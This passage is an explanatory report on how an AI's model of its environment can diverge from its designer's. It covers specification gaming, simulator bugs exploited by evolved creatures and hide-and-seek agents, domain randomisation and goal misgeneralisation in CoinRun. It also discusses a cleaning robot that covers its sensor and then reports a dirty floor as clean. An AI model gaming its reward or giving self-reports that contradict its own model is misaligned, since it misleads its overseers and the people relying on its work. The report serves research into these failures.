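# How an AI's understanding of its environment can diverge from its designer's

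## The intended world, the built world and the AI's model of it

Developers usually train and test AI systems in a smaller, constructed environment, such as a physics simulator, a video game or a sealed computer network, rather than in the real world. The AI comes to represent this environment in some way, and its representation can differ from the designer's understanding. Known cases range from simulated creatures that exploited errors in the simulator's physics to cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which the language model Claude mistook the real internet for a simulation.

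The *intended world* is the environment as the designer conceives it, including its unwritten rules. The *built world* is the environment that the code, data and hardware actually produce. The AI's *world model* is whatever inside the system represents that environment and predicts what will happen in it. A *self-report* is any statement by the AI about its situation, beliefs, reasons or inner workings, whether volunteered or given in answer to a question.

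If the built world differs from the intended one, the designer has made an error. If the AI's model differs from the built world, either the AI has made an error or it divides the same facts up differently. The AI's self-report may also differ from its model.

### The parts of an environment

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the parts as follows. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $w_t$, a full description of how things stand. The agent takes an action $a_t$. A transition rule $M$ then produces the next state, with room for chance in the term $\epsilon_t$:

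$$w_{t+1} = M(w_t, a_t, \epsilon_t)$$

The agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ rather than this state itself, and the observation may be noisy or incomplete. It also receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward.

Suppose a company builds a robot to clean an office. Its dirt sensor, a camera on a short mast, estimates how much dirt is on the floor. The two most important features of the state are $d$, the grams of dirt on the floor, and $c$, which is 1 if something covers the lens and 0 otherwise. The robot can drive, vacuum, wipe its lens or park. Its observation is the sensor reading $s$, and it earns one point for every minute in which $s$ is zero.

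A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. A policy can choose wrongly when one observation fits many states. In Murphy's example, a robot in a maze sees a door, but the maze has many doors and each requires a different turn. A reading of zero is similarly ambiguous, since a clean floor, a covered lens and a dead camera all produce it. An agent therefore needs to carry some internal state from one moment to the next. In Murphy's scheme, the agent predicts how that state will change after an action, then corrects the prediction using the new observation.

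An agent predicts with a world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines this as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the agent's actions affect that change. The model needs only as much detail about the world as prediction and control require.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a test for whether a particular neural network contains a world model. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the model is the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function, applied to the network's internal activity, gives the same place on the plan that a person would get by simplifying the room directly. The function has to be simple because a complicated one might work out the robot's place itself. The test also requires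 that no equally simple function can recover that place directly from the camera image, since the network would then have learned nothing of its own. The test leaves out the effects of actions, so it is less demanding than the survey's definition. But Li and colleagues do not accept good performance as proof, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

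A model's *ontology* is the way it divides the world into things, properties and states. The floor plan contains walls and positions but no crumbs. Two models can divide the same world differently without either being wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions a spinning fan, which counts as a constant part of a room or a constantly changing one depending on how a system represents the room. An *ontology mismatch* exists when the AI and its designer divide the world so differently that the terms of one don't translate readily into the terms of the other.

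### What the designer means and what the code rewards

A *specification* is what the designer writes down: the rules of the environment, the reward and the instructions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word for the task of conveying to a system what its designers want, while DeepMind (2019), the AI laboratory, uses it for the intended functionality itself. This report limits the word to what is written down, to distinguish it from what the designer wants.

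The robot's designer takes "clean" to mean that there is no dirt on the floor, including under the rug, and that the dirt ends up in the bin, not in the corridor. The designer also expects the vase by the door to still be standing and the robot not to treat a dropped phone as litter. The specification contains only one line, which gives the robot a point for every minute in which the sensor reads zero.

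The built world also adds facts. When the lens is clear, $s$ equals $d$, but when something covers the lens, $s$ is zero whatever $d$ is. The code therefore gives the same reward for a spotless floor as for a filthy one with a sticky note over the camera lens. The vase is missing because the designer left it out of the specification, whereas the sticky note stops the hardware from delivering what the specification assumed. A programming mistake can have the same effect. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a memory error in the code that computes its reward. They remark that the programmer would call this a bug, but to the agent it is another fact about its surroundings, and exploiting it is as legitimate a way to earn reward as any other.

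*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, shows this gap by specifying both sides of it. In one environment, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal square, and the agent earns reward only for reaching that square. A separate performance function, which the agent never sees, also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Designers rarely have this second function outside such test environments, because if they had been able to write it, they would have used it as the reward.

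### Two models that fit the same training

The designer trains the robot in a simulated office where nothing covers the lens, so $c$ is always zero and $s$ always equals $d$. The robot could learn either of two models from this training.

In the *floor model*, there is dirt on the floor, vacuuming removes it, the sensor reading shows how much remains, and the robot is rewarded when the dirt is gone. In the *reading model*, there is no dirt, only a number that falls when the robot vacuums in certain places, and the robot is rewarded when that number reaches zero.

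Both models correctly predict every observation and reward in the training record. This is *underdetermination*, in which the data fit two or more models equally well, so training alone cannot determine which one the AI ends up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The encyclopedia also distinguishes cases that further evidence could resolve from cases that no possible evidence could. The robot's case is resolvable, because the two models make different predictions once something covers the lens.

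A closely related problem in machine learning is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to a training procedure that could return many different predictors, all equally good on test data from the same source as the training data. The procedure selects only by score, so its choice among these predictors is arbitrary, and they may behave quite differently once in use. Testing the robot on held-back simulated office days would not help its designer, because the lens is clear on those days too.

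If the designer covers the lens in some of the training runs, the reward has to change as well, for instance by having a person inspect the floor during those runs. Otherwise the code still gives a point a minute for a reading of zero, so the new data contradict the floor model's prediction of when reward comes and support the reading model. More data from the built world makes the AI's model more like the built world, but the designer wanted it to match the intended one.

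A robot with the reading model may not be wrong about anything, since everything in that model is true of the built world. But the model doesn't include dirt, so there is no good answer to whether it represents the floor as clean, which is an ontology mismatch. The floor model, by contrast, can be clearly wrong. If there is a note on the lens and forty grams of dirt on the floor, it represents the floor as clean.

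### What the robot might say

Suppose the robot can also talk. The designer trained it to answer questions in the simulated office, where "yes" was the approved answer to "Is the floor clean?" whenever the sensor read zero. In a real office, a sticky note lands on the lens, the sensor reads zero, and the robot parks on a dirty floor. When someone asks whether the floor is clean, the robot answers "yes".

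If the robot has the floor model, its answer matches the model, but the model is wrong. If it has the reading model, it has learned to use "clean" to mean a reading of zero, so its answer is correct in its own sense of the word and the person who asked has misunderstood it. The answer would contradict the robot's model only in a third, worse case: if the model included both the dirt and the note, but the robot still answered "yes" because that answer earned approval in training whenever the reading was zero.

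The part of the robot that produces sentences might not use its world model. If someone asks why it stopped, the robot could answer "because the floor is clean" only because people say that when they stop cleaning. That answer would have been right every time in the simulated office, so accurate answers in training are weak evidence that the robot's statements come from its world model.

### False beliefs and different goals

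The parked robot could be any of three machines.

| | What its model contains | What it pursues | Lens covered, floor dirty | "Is the floor clean?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken robot | Dirt, and a reading that always matches it | A clean floor | Parks | "Yes" |
| Reading-only robot | The reading | A reading of zero | Parks | "Yes" |
| Informed robot | Dirt, the reading and the note on the lens | A reading of zero | Parks | "Yes" |

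The mistaken robot has the goal its designer wanted but a false belief about the floor, while the informed robot has true beliefs and a different goal. The difference matters to the company that bought the robot, because a second camera would correct the mistaken robot's belief but would not change the informed robot's goal. Training does not settle which of the two the company has either. Reward shapes the policy, whereas a goal is what the finished policy steers towards, and while the lens was clear, a robot that pursued a clean floor and one that pursued a zero reading earned exactly the same reward.

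Amodei and colleagues, who also use a cleaning robot as their running example, describe the same behaviour in two ways. At first, the robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes, which sounds like a flawed goal. Later, they write that the robot "may think the office is clean" if it closes its eyes, which sounds like a false belief.

Attributing beliefs and goals to a machine needs some justification. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes a practical approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Beliefs, desires and actions are then linked, so someone who knows two of them can often infer the third. This works fairly well with animals, because an observer can usually assume that the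 animal wants food, safety or a mate, and can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. Conversation makes the inference harder still, because the model does nothing but talk, and the observer has no other behaviour to compare with its words.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this difficulty for human behaviour, but their argument also applies to machines. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which is what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all of the agent's limitations, including its false beliefs. An observer who knows $\pi$ has to infer both $p$ and $R$, and they prove that any reward function is consistent with $\pi$, given a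 suitable planner. The parked robot might be a competent planner that wants exactly what it is doing, it might want the reverse and always choose the worst available action by that measure, or it might want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

Longer observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations like these are among the simplest available, and that for any sensible explanation there is another of about the same complexity with the opposite reward.

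People infer one another's goals from behaviour every day, and are often right. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about human wants and mistakes that they could not have learned from observation alone. It is uncertain how far these assumptions hold for an AI.

If the robot is assumed to be reasonably competent, a well-chosen experiment can narrow down the explanations for its behavior. The designer could fit a second camera that shows the dirt on the lens. The mistaken robot should then wipe its lens and go back to work, while the informed robot would leave the note where it is. But the reading-only robot would also leave the note there, as would a mistaken robot that cannot make sense of the second camera's pictures.

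The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with many others, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false but not which one. The designer predicted that the robot would keep cleaning until the floor was clean. That prediction assumed that the reward matched the designer's wish, the lens stayed clear, the robot's model kept track of dirt, and its goal concerned the floor. If the robot parks on a dirty floor, at least one of these assumptions was false. To find out which, the designer has to inspect the code and the lens, and look for a way to examine the model other than watching the robot or asking it.

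## Simulated creatures that exploited errors in the physics

A system trained in a simulator can adapt closely to the simulated world even when its designer misunderstands that world. The designer assumes the simulated physics works like ordinary physics, but the code differs from it somewhere, and training rewards behaviour that depends on the difference.

Many of the best-known cases come from digital evolution, in which a program gives each design a score, called its *fitness*, and copies the best scorers with random changes to make the next generation. Researchers mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32. A selection of the most striking stories can't show how often simulators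 go wrong in this way, but it is better evidence of how they go wrong, because the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments.

### Swimmers with free energy

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature had a small neural network that took in signals from its limbs and set the torque at its joints, and the body and network evolved together. In one set of experiments, Sims tried to evolve swimmers by scoring creatures on their speed through simulated water. Some evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very quickly, which moved them at unrealistic speeds.

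The extra speed came from the way the simulator calculated motion. A simulator advances in short time steps, and Sims at first used the simplest rule, the explicit Euler method. This method computes the position and velocity at the end of each step as if velocity and force had stayed constant throughout. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for typical movements, but errors could build up when body parts moved fast.

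A weight on a frictionless spring shows why. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting point, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its angular frequency, which is higher for a spring that oscillates faster. With a time step of $\Delta t$, the Euler method gives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + v_n\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - \omega^2 x_n\,\Delta t$$

For a weight of unit mass, the energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and for a real frictionless spring it never changes. Putting the new position and velocity into this formula gives

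$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2\right) E_n$$

On a suitably scaled graph of velocity against position, the true motion is a circle. The Euler method moves in a straight line along the tangent, so each step ends a little outside the circle on which it began, and the energy grows.

If $\omega\,\Delta t$ is 0.1, the weight's energy grows by 1% at each step. After 100 steps, which is less than two oscillations, it has about 2.7 times the energy it started with. Faster movement makes the error much worse. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, a spring that takes about six seconds per oscillation ($\omega = 1$) gains roughly 10% more energy in ten simulated seconds. A spring that oscillates ten times as fast ends the same ten seconds with about 21,000 times its original energy.

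In *Harmonic motion*, a set of Durham University lecture notes, Frank Krauss and Daniel Maitre derive the same kind of growth for a pendulum. They conclude that a shorter time step slows the growth, but that the method is bound to fail over many swings whatever the step. Their simplest remedy is to calculate the new position from the new velocity instead of the old one, which makes the errors cancel over each full swing.

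A mutation that makes a fin flap slightly faster can bring slightly more free energy, and so slightly more speed and more offspring, even though a creature's joint is not an ideal spring and the simulated water takes some energy away. Sims typically bred 300 creatures at a time and kept the best fifth, so even a small advantage could spread without any creature detecting the error.

Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different error, in the code that handled collisions. If two corners of a creature's own body touched in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. Sims fixed both errors, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

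Another of Sims's difficulties came from his specification rather than from faulty physics. For movement on land, he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, some of them turning somersaults to travel further. More accurate physics would have removed the twitching swimmers, but it would not have prevented this, because a real tower also moves fast as it falls. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started to measure its speed.

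### Soft robots, aircraft brakes and carbon atoms

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator. To save computing time, the simulator set the length of its time step according to the number of cells in the robot's body, with shorter steps for larger bodies. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator pushed these cells back up, and the robots moved quickly across the ground by vibrating.

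The accuracy of the simulated physics depended on a robot's size, although the designers had not intended it to. Evolution could change a robot's size, so it could also change how accurate the physics was. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

In 1997, Robert Feldt wanted to evolve software that would stop an aircraft as it landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software would vary the pressure on the drums to bring it to a quick but smooth stop. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

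This made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. It stored the force on the aircraft as a number of limited size, and a force too large to store rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer after its highest reading. Some of the evolved programs produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero and gave the programs a perfect score for low stress on the aircraft and pilot. On a real carrier, these programs would have braked the aircraft about as violently as the machinery allowed.

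William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to help a group of physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find a new structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The algorithm scored each arrangement using the physicists' own well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and it returned one with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model hadn't ruled this out. After the physicists patched the model, the search produced an arrangement that broke a different law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

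The physicists had probably tested their model on arrangements of atoms that a physicist would consider, which would not include putting all the atoms in one place. A search for the lowest possible energy isn't limited to sensible arrangements, so the model's accuracy on those does little to prevent the search from exploiting errors elsewhere.

Researchers noticed these errors because the results were absurd or too good to be true, which is not a reliable way to find them. An error that made a robot 3% faster would probably be mistaken for a small improvement in the robot's design.

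### Riding on boxes in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports similar behaviour in agents trained by reinforcement learning at OpenAI. Two teams, hiders and seekers, played in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps, where they could move, grab objects and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 96. After that, the hiders gained a point when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite score. Neither team earned points for using the boxes or ramps.

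The hiders first learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. The researchers called this strategy box surfing.

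Agents could surf because they moved by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent grabbed the box under its feet, the box moved with it. A person standing on a box cannot drag it along like this, because their feet push the box back as hard as their hands pull it forward. Unlike Feldt's overflow, this rule was written deliberately and worked as written, but the researchers had overlooked one of its consequences. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter. By then the agents had played 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

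Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other strategies from the same experiment. Some hiders took a box and kept running away with it until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. Others used flaws in the contact physics to remove the ramps from the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

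### What "exploit" describes

In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims presents video outtakes in which his creatures discovered "unexpected methods of cheating". "Cheating" suggests that a creature knew the rules and broke them. Lehman and colleagues are more careful, defining surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. "Exploit" may also describe only what the designer did not expect.

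Box surfing gives some support to this view. Baker and colleagues list it both as one of six strategies that demonstrate their agents' progress and as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment. The seekers learned to surf with the same algorithm and reward as they learned to use ramps. The difference was that the researchers had ramp use in mind, and not surfing. Amodei and colleagues' remark that bugs are, to the agent, simply facts about its surroundings also applies here.

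A solution can be surprising without being an exploit. Antoine Cully and colleagues looked for ways a damaged six-legged robot could walk, including one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk if its feet never touched the ground, but in simulation it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution because it did not depend on a bug.

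A better definition is that a behaviour exploits an error if it succeeds only because the simulated world differs from the one the designer intended. The designer can test this by correcting the error and training again. Twitching would lose its advantage in a simulator that conserved energy, while climbing a ramp would still work in an arena without surfing. Under this definition, "exploit" describes a real property of the behaviour, and a designer who already knew about the bug could still use the word. Calling a behaviour an exploit does not imply that the agent knows about the intended world, so it is not evidence that the agent intended to cheat.

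An exploit also doesn't show that the agent understands the error. A falling tower needs no model of its environment, because its shape is enough to make it fall. The twitching swimmer had a neural network, but its task didn't require the network to represent time steps or energy. Its body suited the Euler method because faster ancestors had left more offspring. In a corrected simulator it would presumably keep twitching but gain little speed from it.

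The hide-and-seek agents are a harder case. They had a memory, and the layout of the arena changed from game to game, so they had to find a suitable box and ramp each time. Baker and colleagues also tested the agents' memory. In one test, an agent watched six boxes move left or right until a wall hid them. The researchers then kept the agent's network fixed and trained a small classifier to predict from its memory how many boxes had gone each way. This is similar to the test for a world model that Li and colleagues propose.

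Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly worse on this test than agents trained only to explore. They did very well on it at the first stage of the game, when they could only run and chase, but later lost the ability. On another test of memory, locking a box and returning to where they had started, agents from the final stage were 20% better than those from the first. The agents could surf without keeping a consistently better record of where hidden objects were. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that it was not clear whether the agents organised their knowledge in a humanlike way.

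### Training in many simulators at once

To protect against simulator errors they have not noticed, engineers usually use *domain randomisation*, which means training the agent in many variants of the simulator so that it cannot rely on the details of any one of them.

Let $\xi$ stand for the simulator's adjustable settings and $J(\pi, \xi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns with those settings. Ordinary training looks for the policy that earns most with one fixed set. Domain randomisation draws new settings from a distribution $P$ again and again during training, and looks for the policy with the highest average over all of them:

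$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides domain randomisation into two types. Visual randomisation changes the lighting, textures and backgrounds, while dynamics randomisation changes physical properties such as mass, joint friction and contact forces. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), the aim is for the real world to fall within the range of conditions that the agent met in training.

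Suppose a simulated robot can gain ten metres per run from a quirk that appears only within a narrow range of friction. At any other friction, it loses two metres by attempting the trick. If the designer fixes the friction inside that range, the robot gains from the trick on every run. If the friction varies and falls in the range in only 5% of runs, the trick changes the robot's distance by an average of $0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 2 = -1.4$ metres per run, and training will tend to remove the habit. A robot that could sense the friction might still learn to use the trick only where it works.

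The method has succeeded outside simulation. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) traces its use for real-world navigation to work by Sadeghi and Levine in 2017. Another group soon popularised it for robots that handle objects. It appeals to engineers mainly because they can train a policy without real-world data. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), it was one of the most common approaches to the problem by 2025 and can reduce every kind of gap between simulation and reality, whereas some alternatives help only with perception. Researchers have since extended it beyond robots. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents that use software tools, adding noisy text, temporary tool failures and irrelevant tools to their training.

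Domain randomization works less well on physical robots when the simulator variants are chosen without real data. *Dual Variational Autoencoders* reports that the resulting policies tend to do worse in the real world than those from adaptive methods, which adjust the variants during training, often using real measurements. The mathematical guarantees for the basic method can also be weak. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the loss in performance that grows as $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling $N$ makes the bound more than eight times looser. The paper favours fitting the range of variants to existing data from the real system.

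Randomisation cannot remove an error that every variant shares. The survey *World Models* describes randomisation as often insufficient for errors in how things move, because changing a physics engine's settings leaves its basic assumptions in place, such as that objects are rigid when they touch. The same applies if the simulator is a learned model and all the variants inherit its mistakes.

Randomizing the simulation's parameters would not remove the energy error in the Euler method. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, a designer could vary a spring's frequency at random between $\omega = 5$ and $\omega = 20$, and the spring would still gain between 0.25% and 4% in energy per step. Varying the time step as well would not help, since each step multiplies the energy by $1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$, which is always greater than one. Fast movement would add energy in every variant, so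 the designer would have to replace the method.

In the hide-and-seek experiment, Baker and colleagues varied the number of agents and boxes, the shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls, because they found that this helped the agents discover new strategies. All six stages, including box surfing, appeared only when the walls varied. Without walls, the agents reached four stages at most. The rule that made surfing possible was the same in every arena, so varying the layouts did not discourage surfing and seems to have helped the agents discover it.

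Charles Ofria had a similar problem in an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

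Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This removed the cue, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

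A trial on a physical robot avoids the simulator's errors. Cully's team used simulation only to build a large collection of gaits, then let the damaged robot try them in the real world. It took the robot less than two minutes to find one that worked. But such trials cover only the conditions they are run in, and few engineers would want to test Feldt's brakes this way.

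## CoinRun: an agent that ran past the coin

An AI can learn the wrong goal even in a simulator that works as its designer intended. The usual example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen before. A program generates as many levels as needed, and agents earn reward only by collecting the coin.

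In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain the problem.

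The agents often collected the moved coin because it tended to lie on their way. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that could not see the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as before.

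Agents could learn to pursue the coin when its position varied in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and randomizing more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

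Let $R$ be a reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the original training levels, a run that earned one would also have earned the other, so $R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$ for every run $\tau$. Every policy $\pi$ therefore had the same average reward under both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R'(\tau)\right]$$

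If the designers had swapped $R$ for $R'$, training would have gone exactly the same way. This is underdetermination again, and another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have resolved it. The layouts varied widely, which taught the agents to get past many kinds of obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies the same problem in training an AI to answer questions and proves a general version of it. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, training may produce an agent with the wrong goal, provided the process may return any capable agent with a perfect training score.

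The goal an agent learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the patterns that its network and training algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn than moving to the coin. When the coin is in the middle of a level, the two behaviors no longer earn the same reward, because an agent that jumps over the coin and runs to the end earns nothing.

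### An agent that followed the wrong guide

The CoinRun agent could not observe that it had missed a reward. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which a different agent could observe its past reward and still kept making mistakes. This agent moved through a simulated 3D space and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow this partner and remember the route.

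The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could have worked out from the penalties that the order was wrong and started to explore. But its partner had always been right in training, so it had never needed to stop following because of a penalty.

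When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This failure of capability harmed the agent much less than competently following the wrong guide did.

### Whether the agent represented the coin

The CoinRun agent might have represented the coin as an object without having it as a goal, as the informed cleaning robot does with dirt. Or its model might not have included the coin as a separate object.

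*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a behavioural test of intention. If an agent is running to get the coin, it should change its behaviour once the coin is guaranteed. With a coin directly in front of it, the standard agent kept heading for the end of the level, whereas an agent trained with coins in varied places did not. This suggests that the standard agent did not intend to get the coin, but an agent that knew about coins and didn't want them would have behaved the same way.

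Langosco and colleagues therefore looked at the agents' predictions. Each agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

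The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The critic had associated reward with the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so it is hard to say what the agent as a whole was trying to reach.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its performance, but when its internal state determined whether it asked, the agent asked only after making a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a coin in an unusual place would not have looked unfamiliar to the agent.

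*Understanding RL Vision* appears to contradict this. It examined a network trained on the original game and found a pattern of activity in a middle layer that responded to coins. At one point, the critic's estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. When researchers later tested this network on levels where the coin had been moved, it also ran past the coin.

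The position of the yellow-brown shape may reconcile these findings. It happened to be next to a wall, as every coin had been in training. The network may have had a single category for a coin beside a wall, which a coin in the middle of a level would not fit. That would be an ontology mismatch, because the designers think of the coin and the end of the level as two things. It would also fit the article's "diversity hypothesis", which holds that researchers can find features they understand only where the training data is varied enough. But the article calls this hypothesis highly unproven, and nobody designed these experiments to test for such a category.

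The article also shows why it is difficult to prove that a network does not represent something. When the researchers edited the network to blind it to buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20%. The edited network must have had another way to detect buzzsaws that the researchers had not found. A CoinRun agent could likewise represent the coin in a form that nobody has looked for. Conversely, a coin feature that affects the critic's estimates need not affect the actor's moves.

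Human categories can be misleading even for simpler objects. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to follow colour more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later tested agents on a green line against a red one, and their choices correlated clearly with those in the original test. A screen makes yellow out of red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either. An agent that looks for red will also detect the red line, so it may seem to prefer lines when it has only learned to look for red light.

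### Whether the agent made a mistake

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent did nothing wrong. The task, as described in the paper that introduced the game, is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", and nothing in training showed whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. A person who had learned the game only from the training levels might also have run to the end. Langosco and colleagues accept that the reward was underspecified, and Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation in general involves underspecification, because the feedback is correct but fits several goals.

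Goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the goal the agent learned and the one its designer intended. The sceptic is right that the agent did not misread its training, but the mismatch is a problem for the designer whether or not the agent is to blame.

Agents can also learn the wrong goal when the training data does distinguish it from the right one. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing. The researchers trained agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested them on 200-step episodes. The agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well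 in short episodes, so training did little to correct this. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

### Finding the levels that reveal the goal

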